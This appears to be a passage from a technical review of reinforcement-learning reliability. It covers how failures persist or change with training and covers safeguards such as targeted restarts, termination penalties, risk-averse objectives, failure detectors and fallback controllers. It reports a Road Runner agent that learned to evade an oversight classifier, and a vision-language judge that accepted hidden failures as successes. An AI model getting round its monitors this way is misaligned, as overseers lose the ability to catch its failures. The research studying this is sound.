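A frozen policy can't forget anything more, but it still lacks whatever the network had forgotten by the time training stopped. If the Pong agent were frozen at a good moment, it would almost never attempt a catastrophe, but if it were frozen a little later, it could do so regularly while scoring nearly the same. The results cover only the original game, so they can't show how either policy would perform under changed conditions.

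### When more training pays for failure

In Road Runner, another of the group's games, the failure rate rose again for a different reason. The player controls a bird running from a coyote, and the group counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of that level, which can earn more points than moving on to the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first.

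After 16 million frames, the agent found a way around the classifier. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The classifier probably missed these deaths, and so did not penalise them, because that part of the screen looked different from its training examples. The behaviour was a good solution to the reward the agent actually received, so more training made failure more common by giving the agent time to discover it.

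The group spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the classifier's training data and then retrained the classifier. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

### Five runs that got worse

Training can also undo a good policy when the old failures are still in the data. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) updates a 20-year-old predecessor of DQN and tests it on a physical cart-pole system built from industrial parts, where the cart has to swing up a hanging pole and then balance it. The algorithm keeps all the data it collects and trains on the whole set after each episode.

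The group ran training five times, each for 500 episodes of 20 seconds. Every run produced a good policy within 120 episodes, and most policies from episodes 100 to 200 could balance the pole for a whole test. After about 200 episodes, performance declined in all five runs. Most of the later policies let the pole tilt too far, dropped it, or let the cart leave the middle of its track.

Lange's group compares the decline to overfitting, in which a network fits its training data too closely, but leaves the cause open. In another experiment, they trained three new networks from scratch on the first 134 episodes of one run, without collecting new data. All three became about as good as the original policy, and two then deteriorated in a similar way. Because their data was fixed, this deterioration can't have come from failures disappearing from the data as the policies improved.

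The later data doesn't seem to have been bad either, since a network trained from scratch on all 500 episodes of one run produced a policy at least as good as the best original one. The repeated updates are therefore a likely cause. Algorithms of this type adjust their estimates of future cost towards other estimates, which Echevarrieta and colleagues list among the causes of unstable training because errors can compound.

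Stopping training early is an obvious remedy, and Lange's group ended its later runs at 200 episodes. However, this requires recognising a good checkpoint, and the group's single 20-second test after each training episode was a poor guide. The policy from episode 105 passed this test, but when the group ran it five more times for up to four minutes, in several runs it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. If the risk of failure is constant over time, a policy with a 10% chance of dropping the pole in 20 seconds has a 72% chance of dropping it in four minutes.

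The short tests could also make policies look worse than they were. Between episodes 120 and 200, performance seemed to decline slightly because the starting states had become harder. Each test began after the network's update, and the updates took longer as the data grew, so the pole had more time to stop swinging and was harder to swing up. Some later policies did very badly in their single test because the cart started near the end of the track. When Lange and colleagues retested these policies from random starts, they did about as well as neighbouring policies.

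Training episodes were no better as a measure of reliability, because they included random actions. With only 5% random actions, the pole regularly fell within 20 seconds, even under policies that could balance it for several minutes without any.

RTPO's airline agent, whose success rate also fell late in training, is another example of a decline after a peak.

### The failures that remain

Even when training steadily reduces failures, it reduces some kinds faster than others. Suppose that in the model, one kind of failure occurs in 9% of episodes and an unrelated kind in 1%. After 9,000 episodes, the first has dropped to about 0.99% and the second to 0.53%. The rarer kind has become less frequent, but its share of all failures has grown from a tenth to about a third.

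As training went on, the book-inserting robot less often failed to push the book in far enough or to seat it after letting go. Dropped books made up a larger share of the remaining failures, but Liu's group reports that drops did not become more frequent.

Language-model agents show signs of a similar shift. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on online shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web search. Their system, ECHO, trains the agent alongside a second language model that writes advice on its attempts. They took three neighbouring checkpoints each from early, middle and late training and ran all nine on the same held-out tasks. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a short diagnosis of each failed attempt, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses with similar ones close together.

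In shopping and search, the failures formed fairly compact clusters that moved considerably between early and late training. In the household and science tasks, the early and late clusters were more spread out and partly overlapped, so some errors persisted. The group concludes that training changes which errors are most common, rather than only shrinking a fixed set of them.

The maps contain no counts, so they can't show whether any kind of error became more frequent or the others just disappeared faster. They also depend on a language model's explanations of failures, and in Shen's coding experiments, models were poor at identifying the decisive step.

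Li and colleagues also tested an adviser that stayed fixed while the agent learned. With the smaller of two agents, final scores were 5.5 to 14.3 points lower than with an adviser that kept learning. They attribute this to fixed advice going out of date as the agent's errors change. In the shopping task, the fixed adviser looked strong at first and fell behind later, which fits their explanation. But a fixed adviser also never learns to give better advice about the same errors, so the lower scores aren't clear evidence that the errors changed.

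### Failures that are harder to notice

The remaining failures can also change in ways that make them harder to detect. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model judged from the final picture whether the arm had succeeded. The group focused on a failure called the *hover*, in which the arm holds the cube above the tray floor and never lets go.

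The arm followed a script with a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which to release the cube. In each round, the group made 100 attempts, kept those that the simulator confirmed as successes, and fitted new settings to them. The judge played no part in the training. The table compares the trained arm with one that kept its original random settings, averaged over 20 seeds and five rounds:

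| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained arm made far fewer undetected errors overall, but the judge missed a larger share of the errors that remained because the cube now tended to hover lower. When the cube was below the rim of the tray, the camera could not see the gap underneath it. The judge accepted 82 of the trained arm's 91 hovers below the rim, but only 4 of the 84 at or above it.

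Relying on the judge to measure the improvement would have overstated it. Hovers became about nine times rarer, but the hovers the judge caught became about 12 times rarer.

Some of this effect comes from how the group fitted the settings. Fitting them to all attempts, including the failed ones, didn't improve success but still raised the judge's acceptance of hovers to 41.4%. The script also used the same height settings whether or not the arm let go, so learning to release the cube lower made the hovers lower too. Because the group capped the probability of letting go at 98%, the trained arm still held on to the cube in about 2% of attempts, and more training could not have removed these failures.

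Guan and colleagues caution that a neural policy might not link the two heights in this way, and that their result comes from one judge, one task and one camera position. The result is a clear example of how a detector's accuracy can change while the detector stays the same, but it can't show how common the problem is among policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Such shifts are also a risk for Uesato's failure predictor, which learned from early checkpoints.

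### Old conditions, new conditions or both

How much additional training helps under changed conditions depends on where it takes place. Take again the humanoid that fell in 90% of the episodes in which it entered a deep lean, and so in 2.7% of all episodes on a polished floor. Suppose that each fall reduces its chance of falling from the lean by 1%, and that whatever it learns on one floor works equally well on the other. The model then gives the amount of training needed to cut the failure rate on the polished floor to 0.27%:

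| Training floor | Episodes with the lean | Training episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry only | 0.01% | 10 million |
| Polished only | 3% | 33,000 |
| 90% dry, 10% polished | 0.31% | 324,000 |

Training on the dry floor would eventually work, but it takes 300 times as long because the humanoid rarely enters the lean there. Training on the mixture requires about 32,000 episodes on the polished floor, nearly as many as training on that floor alone. The humanoid learns little about the lean from the dry episodes, but they should help keep it from forgetting how to walk on a dry floor.

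Most of the evidence concerns more training under the old conditions. The experiments by Lipton, Saunders and Lange, the ECHO study and the tray experiment all tested agents on the tasks they had trained on. They show that failures can level off, return or change in kind even when conditions stay the same. In Suau's maze, returns on ice fell as training continued without ice. More training under the old conditions can therefore worsen performance under new ones, a possibility not covered in the table.

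There is less evidence on training under the new conditions alone. The gridworld agents in Wibowo's experiment kept learning after a change, but five runs per setting are too few to trace a decline in rare failures. Bono's experiments are a reason for caution, since agents trained in a noisy game often did worse in it than agents trained without noise.

The book-inserting robot comes closest to the mixture, because its wider range of starting errors presumably still included the small ones from the first half of training. But its training figures combine easy and difficult starts, so they don't show how fast failures declined for each. When tested separately after training, the policies failed in 3.6% of cases without added starting errors, 8.6% with errors across the full training range, and 12.8% with errors 50% larger.

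In Cobbe's CoinRun experiments, more varied training reduced failures on new levels, but every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the results don't show how failures decline with longer training. Measuring that decline would require testing checkpoints from throughout a training run under both the old and the new conditions. If a policy rarely fails, these tests take many episodes even under one set of conditions, as Uesato's comparison of humanoid checkpoints showed.

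## Training and safeguards aimed at the remaining failures

Ordinary training is slow to correct the last failures because few episodes contain them. An engineer who knows where these failures happen can start more episodes there. In the deep-lean example, the humanoid needed 10 million dry-floor episodes to cut its failure rate on the polished floor to 0.27%. If a tenth of the dry-floor episodes began in the lean, it would need about 10,000 to reach the same rate.

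### Restarts before a hard movement

Chen (2026) tested this in *BlinkMimic* on a simulated humanoid that imitates 40 recorded human movements, averaging 3.7 minutes each. An episode fails if the height or tilt of the robot's body strays too far from the recording. The policy practises mostly inside a neural network that imitates the simulator, starting from states that simulated robots have recently visited.

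After the average score reached its target, a few recordings still ended in failure. Most of these failures came from one recording, in which the robot rolls on the floor and then stands up. Repairing the recording didn't help, and neither did adding simulator data from the points of failure to the learned model.

The movement itself was learnable. A policy trained on this recording alone failed all 16 tests up to iteration 1,000 and none of the 128 tests from iteration 1,250 on. But in the full mix, only 0.6% to 1.5% of restarts were in the ten seconds before the hard spot. When Chen put 10% of restarts in this window, the policy had 0 failures in 256 attempts at six checkpoints. A policy trained from the same seed without the change failed 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% of the time at the last three of these checkpoints.

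This result comes from a single seed, and the unchanged run was also improving, so the restarts may mainly have removed the failures sooner. Zero failures in 256 shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%.

Chen then automated the search for hard moments. Every 125 iterations, a separate simulation runs the deployed policy through all the recordings and records where it fails. Training then begins 15% of restarts at those points or in the ten seconds before them, because a failure usually develops from earlier drift. Failures recorded during training would be a poor guide because the policy in training faces random disturbances that the deployed policy doesn't. Some moments may be impossible to learn under those disturbances, and training would keep restarting at them if it used those failures.

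The table shows how many late tests failed in each of three seeds, for two versions of the training method:

| | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 23, 22, 10 | 2, 10, 2 |
| Final version | 10, 0, 8 | 1, 8, 0 |

Before running the earlier comparison, Chen specified that the search would count as effective if failures fell by at least 40% on average and in at least two of the three seeds. They fell by about 75%. The final version had fewer failures to remove because of other improvements. The total fell from 18 to 9, but one seed got worse, and Chen doesn't consider the effect established for that version.

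The search had almost no effect on average return in the final version (0.860 with it, 0.861 without). Its main drawback is the extra computing time, which in an early form was 20 milliseconds on top of the 121 each iteration otherwise took. Restarts also take time to have an effect. When a failure was new, 18.2% of restarts went to the window before it, but only 2.5% of the practice in the learned model started there for about 400 iterations, until older data had left the buffer.

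Failures can also return. In one run of the final version, the policy at iteration 3,100 failed all four tests on a recording of falling and getting up, long after it had met its target. Chen considers such relapses the most valuable problem to work on next.

### A test that could miss the benefit

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, had tried a similar idea with less apparent success. Their simulated car had to reach a target without hitting the boundary or another vehicle that moved at random. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. Ferguson and Law stored the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward and began some later episodes from these states.

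The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Average reward is a poor measure of whether it crashed less. The car earned 1 point for reaching the target, lost 1 point for crashing, and got nothing for running out of time. Suppose it originally reached the target in 980 of 1,000 episodes and crashed in 20. If greater caution led it to reach the target in 970, crash in 10 and run out of time in 20, crashes would halve but the average reward would still be 0.96. Ferguson and Law report no crash rates for the comparison, so it doesn't establish whether replay made the car more reliable.

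Their method also had a weakness that Chen's avoids. It restarted the car at the beginning of the failed episode rather than right before the crash. Because the other vehicle moved at random, the same start might not lead to the same danger again.

Restarts can also help under changed conditions if they cover the right states, as they did for Lan's humanoids after takeovers. Lan's group did not have to know in advance which posture would cause a fall, but it needed a simulator that could start the body in any recorded state.

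### Penalties and varied data in diabetes control

Engineers who can't restart a system at its most dangerous moments can still change the reward or the training data. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) did both in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, an early study of automatic insulin dosing. They trained SAC agents on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They counted a ten-day test run as a catastrophic failure if blood glucose fell below 5 milligrams per decilitre, a level from which recovery is very unlikely.

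Their reward was always negative, and it was lowest at dangerous glucose levels. Since extreme glucose levels ended the episode, an agent could reduce its total losses by driving glucose to an extreme quickly. The group therefore subtracted 100,000 points whenever an episode ended this way. In a subset of six patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of test runs. Part of this effect probably came from removing the incentive to end the episode. The humanoid has no such incentive, because it earns points for every step it stays up.

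The group also varied the training data. On seven difficult patients, agents that faced new meal times and sensor noise in every training episode failed in 0.15% of test runs. Agents that trained without this variation failed in 2.05%, although one patient accounted for most of these failures.

The choice of checkpoint had an even larger effect across all 30 patients. Nearly half of the test runs failed when the group used the last checkpoint from each training run. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average risk in separate ten-day trials still left almost a fifth of runs failing, so average risk was a poor way to choose a safe policy, even though the risk measure was designed to reflect medical danger. The failure rate dropped to 0.07% when the group first discarded every checkpoint that had let glucose fall below 30 in these trials, then chose the one with the lowest risk from the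 rest.

These improvements required a lot of data, about 16.5 simulated years per patient to train an agent from scratch. The failure rates also apply only to the simulator, where patients never eat to correct low blood sugar, although real patients commonly do.

### Giving bad episodes more weight

A termination penalty works only for disasters that someone has defined in advance. Risk-averse training instead gives more weight to episodes with low returns, whatever caused them. It usually maximizes conditional value at risk, the average return of the worst episodes.

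The direct method is to learn only from the worst share of episodes, which wastes most of the data and slows learning. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) tests this method and a modified one on a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart. On one side of the track, random noise with a mean of zero changes the reward at every step, so training on average return gives an agent no reason to avoid that side. Both methods learned to avoid it. The direct method learned relatively slowly, and the modified method reached a high return. The risk was a noisy reward rather than a fall, so the result doesn't show that either method prevents falls.

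Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested risk-averse policies on a real four-legged robot. Their method keeps all the episodes but penalises low returns further. In simplified form, it scores a trajectory with return $R(\tau)$ as

$$R(\tau) - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max\big(0,\ \eta - R(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that counts as the worst, $\eta$ is a threshold near the highest return among those episodes, and $\lambda$ is a weight that training adjusts. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, an episode that falls 100 points short of the threshold is penalized another 200 points. The policy therefore gains more from improving its worst episodes than from slightly improving good ones.

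All the policies trained on flat ground in simulation. Zeng and Dixit then tested an ordinary PPO policy and two risk-averse ones on flat ground, on a ramp and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. Each policy had 15 trials in each setting:

| | PPO | Risk-averse, worst 25% | Risk-averse, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, flat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, ramp | 30% | 70% | 55% |
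| Success, grass | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| Reward per second, flat | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Reward per second, ramp | 1.18 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Reward per second, grass | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

The most risk-averse policy earned 22% less reward than PPO on flat ground and had the highest success rate on grass. The moderately risk-averse policy earned only 3% less on flat ground and did better than PPO on the ramp by both measures. With 15 trials each, a difference such as 85% against 55% could be due to chance.

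The most risk-averse policy failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, but this kind of failure may do no harm. PPO tended to lose its balance when its feet made unexpected contact. If only falls counted as catastrophic, the most risk-averse policy might have been the most reliable on the ramp as well.

Risk aversion helped under only some of the changed conditions. In simulation, the most risk-averse policy had nearly twice PPO's mean return when joint commands arrived late or the velocity readings drifted. PPO did best on a 20-degree slope and when the strength of the joints' response varied.

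Because no level of caution was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot try all three policies and gradually favour the one that earned the most reward. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On grass, it rejected the policy with the highest success rate and divided its choices between the other two. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that selecting by reward can discard a safer policy that earns less reward.

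### Randomised training conditions

Risk-averse training changes how much each episode counts, but the policy can only learn from bad episodes that occur during training. Randomising the conditions produces more kinds of bad episodes. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction or joint strength, and the policy learns to do well on average over the whole range.

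A policy with memory can also learn to infer the conditions it faces. Ferguson and Law demonstrated this in a small task where an agent had to stop at a target and could not turn back if it overshot. The strength of its acceleration varied by a factor of ten between episodes and its drag by a factor of 100, and the agent could observe neither directly. Agents trained with a history of two steps often overshot. Those trained with four or more steps reached the target in over 95% of episodes, because they could infer the conditions from how their first actions had changed their speed.

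Such a policy can still fail before it has gathered that information. On a very slippery floor, its first step needs to be cautious, and it can learn this from randomised training only if the training includes floors that slippery.

Randomisation can protect against only a narrow range of changes. Zeng and Dixit randomised joint strength, joint damping and sensor noise for all their robot policies, including PPO. None of these properties resembled a ramp, and PPO succeeded in only 30% of trials on one. Because every policy received the same randomisation, the experiment can't show how much it helped or how much it reduced reward.

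Training on varied conditions may make a policy less reliable in familiar ones. Cobbe's CoinRun agents that saw a new level in every episode were far more reliable on new levels than agents trained on only 100, but they failed about three times as often on their training levels as the 100-level agents did on theirs. A humanoid trained on every kind of floor might likewise fall slightly more often on a dry floor than one trained only on dry floors, unless it has the capacity and training time to learn them all.

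### Detectors and fallback controllers

Some failures will remain after training, so engineers also try to catch them while the policy is running. A detector monitors the policy, and when it raises an alarm, a *fallback controller*, usually simpler and more cautious, takes over.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops detectors that don't need examples of failure. Many robot policies plan several actions at a time, so successive plans overlap. One detector compares these plans, because if they differ strongly about the same moment, the policy may be behaving erratically. Another uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress with the task. This work mostly concerns policies that learned from demonstrations, but comparing overlapping plans could work for any policy that plans ahead.

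An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the fallback to prevent the failure, and the five-step warning in Lipton's Cart-Pole experiments came too late. The fallback also has to cope with whatever posture the original policy leaves the agent in. Lan's humanoid policies often failed to do this when one took over from another.

When failures are rare, most alarms will probably be false. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 10,000 episodes, and a detector catches nine of these failures in time but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other episodes. The fallback then takes over about 109 times, but only nine takeovers are necessary. If the fallback fails in 5% of takeovers, it causes or fails to prevent about five failures. With the one the detector missed, the total is about six instead of ten. If the fallback fails in 10% of takeovers, the total rises to about 12, and the robot would be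 safer without the detector.

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, let the learned policy's own estimate of future reward decide when to switch. At each step, their program compares this estimate with the best one so far in the episode. If it has improved by a small fixed amount, the learned policy acts. If not, the fallback usually acts, but the learned policy still gets its way with a probability that shrinks over time:

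$$\rho_t = p_{\text{relax}}\,\lambda^t$$

A setting of $p_{\text{relax}} = 0$ is the most conservative, and higher values give the learned policy more freedom.

The group proves that this arrangement reaches the goal at least as reliably as the fallback is guaranteed to. The estimate has an upper limit, so it can improve by the fixed amount only a finite number of times. The random exceptions also stop eventually, because $\lambda$ is below 1. After that, only the fallback acts. The proof doesn't require the estimates to be accurate, which matters because estimates of future reward can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states.

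The method was tested with PPO policies on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The conservative setting reached the goal in all 30 trials at every stage of training, but earned less reward than the freer settings once PPO had become competent. At the end of training, the freest setting earned about as much reward as PPO alone and also reached the goal every time.

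In that setting, the guarantee hardly matters within a single episode. Bolychev and colleagues set $p_{\text{relax}}$ to 0.95 and $\lambda$ to 0.9999, so after 1,000 steps the learned policy still acts at least 86% of the time. Its good results therefore mostly reflect how good the PPO policy had become. Thirty successes in 30 trials are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

The guarantee depends on having a fallback that can reach the goal from any state. The group could build one from standard control methods for these two tasks, but nobody has such a controller for a falling humanoid. A fallback designed for a dry floor may also lose its guarantee on a slippery one, where the learned policy needs help.

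### Learning after deployment

These safeguards leave the learned policy's weights unchanged. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that many deployed policies should keep learning. Their argument applies when the system still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment and cannot reach the best possible policy. The policy's own actions can alter its surroundings, machines wear out, goals change, and situations arise that training didn't include. A policy that keeps learning can use the reward to adapt to these changes, instead of getting worse until someone retrains it.

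They demonstrate this with a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. Two agents learned with the same algorithm, but one kept learning while the other used copies frozen every 30,000 steps. On a normal pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as the learning agent once learning had converged. On the rusting one, the frozen copies eventually applied too little force to overcome the friction, while the learning agent continued to raise the pendulum. They repeated the experiment 30 times and saw the same trend.

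Their commercial examples also show gains. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from each match, and the company credits it with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its code-suggestion model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of the ones they saw.

All of these results concern performance. A poor match or code suggestion does little harm, and the company gets millions of them to learn from. Rust affects every swing of the pendulum, so its effect shows up in the reward immediately. A robot that falls once in every 1,000 episodes has few falls to learn from, and each one may break it.

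Fox and colleagues found direct evidence of the risk when they took agents trained on one simulated patient and continued their training on others. Without any data from the new patient, the agents had no catastrophic failures, but they controlled glucose better than a standard controller in only about 40% of test runs. After ten rounds of training on the new patient, they did better in 59.6%. Over the same training, the failure rate rose to 0.5% after five rounds, then fell to 0.22% by the end.

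The agents performed better on average but became less reliable as they adapted. Fox and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to treat too aggressively. The researchers had also removed the termination penalty for this stage, assuming that already stable policies no longer needed it, so a different reward might have prevented some of the failures.

Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that continued learning is unsafe by arguing that frozen policies aren't safe either, because they degrade or depend on people to intervene. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready. Their argument is a good one against leaving a policy frozen indefinitely in a changing world, but a weaker one for letting every update take effect immediately, since Saunders's Pong agents attempted catastrophes much less often when learning was switched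 off.

Every update also produces a new policy that earlier tests don't cover. For a humanoid, the 2,995 failure-free episodes needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% take about 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each. If the policy changed every two hours, each version would be replaced before its test was finished. A simulator could run the episodes much faster, but the results would only be valid if it reproduced whatever had changed in the real world.

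An engineer could instead let a copy of the policy learn from the new data, test the copy, and replace the deployed policy only if the copy passes. This suits gradual changes such as rust, which leave time for testing, but not sudden ones, such as when a humanoid steps onto a wet floor. For sudden changes, a policy with memory may be a better choice, because it can adapt within an episode while its weights stay fixed. A tester can also measure in advance how often it fails to adapt in time. Behdin and colleagues accept that adapting through memory can count as a form of continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough over a long deployment.
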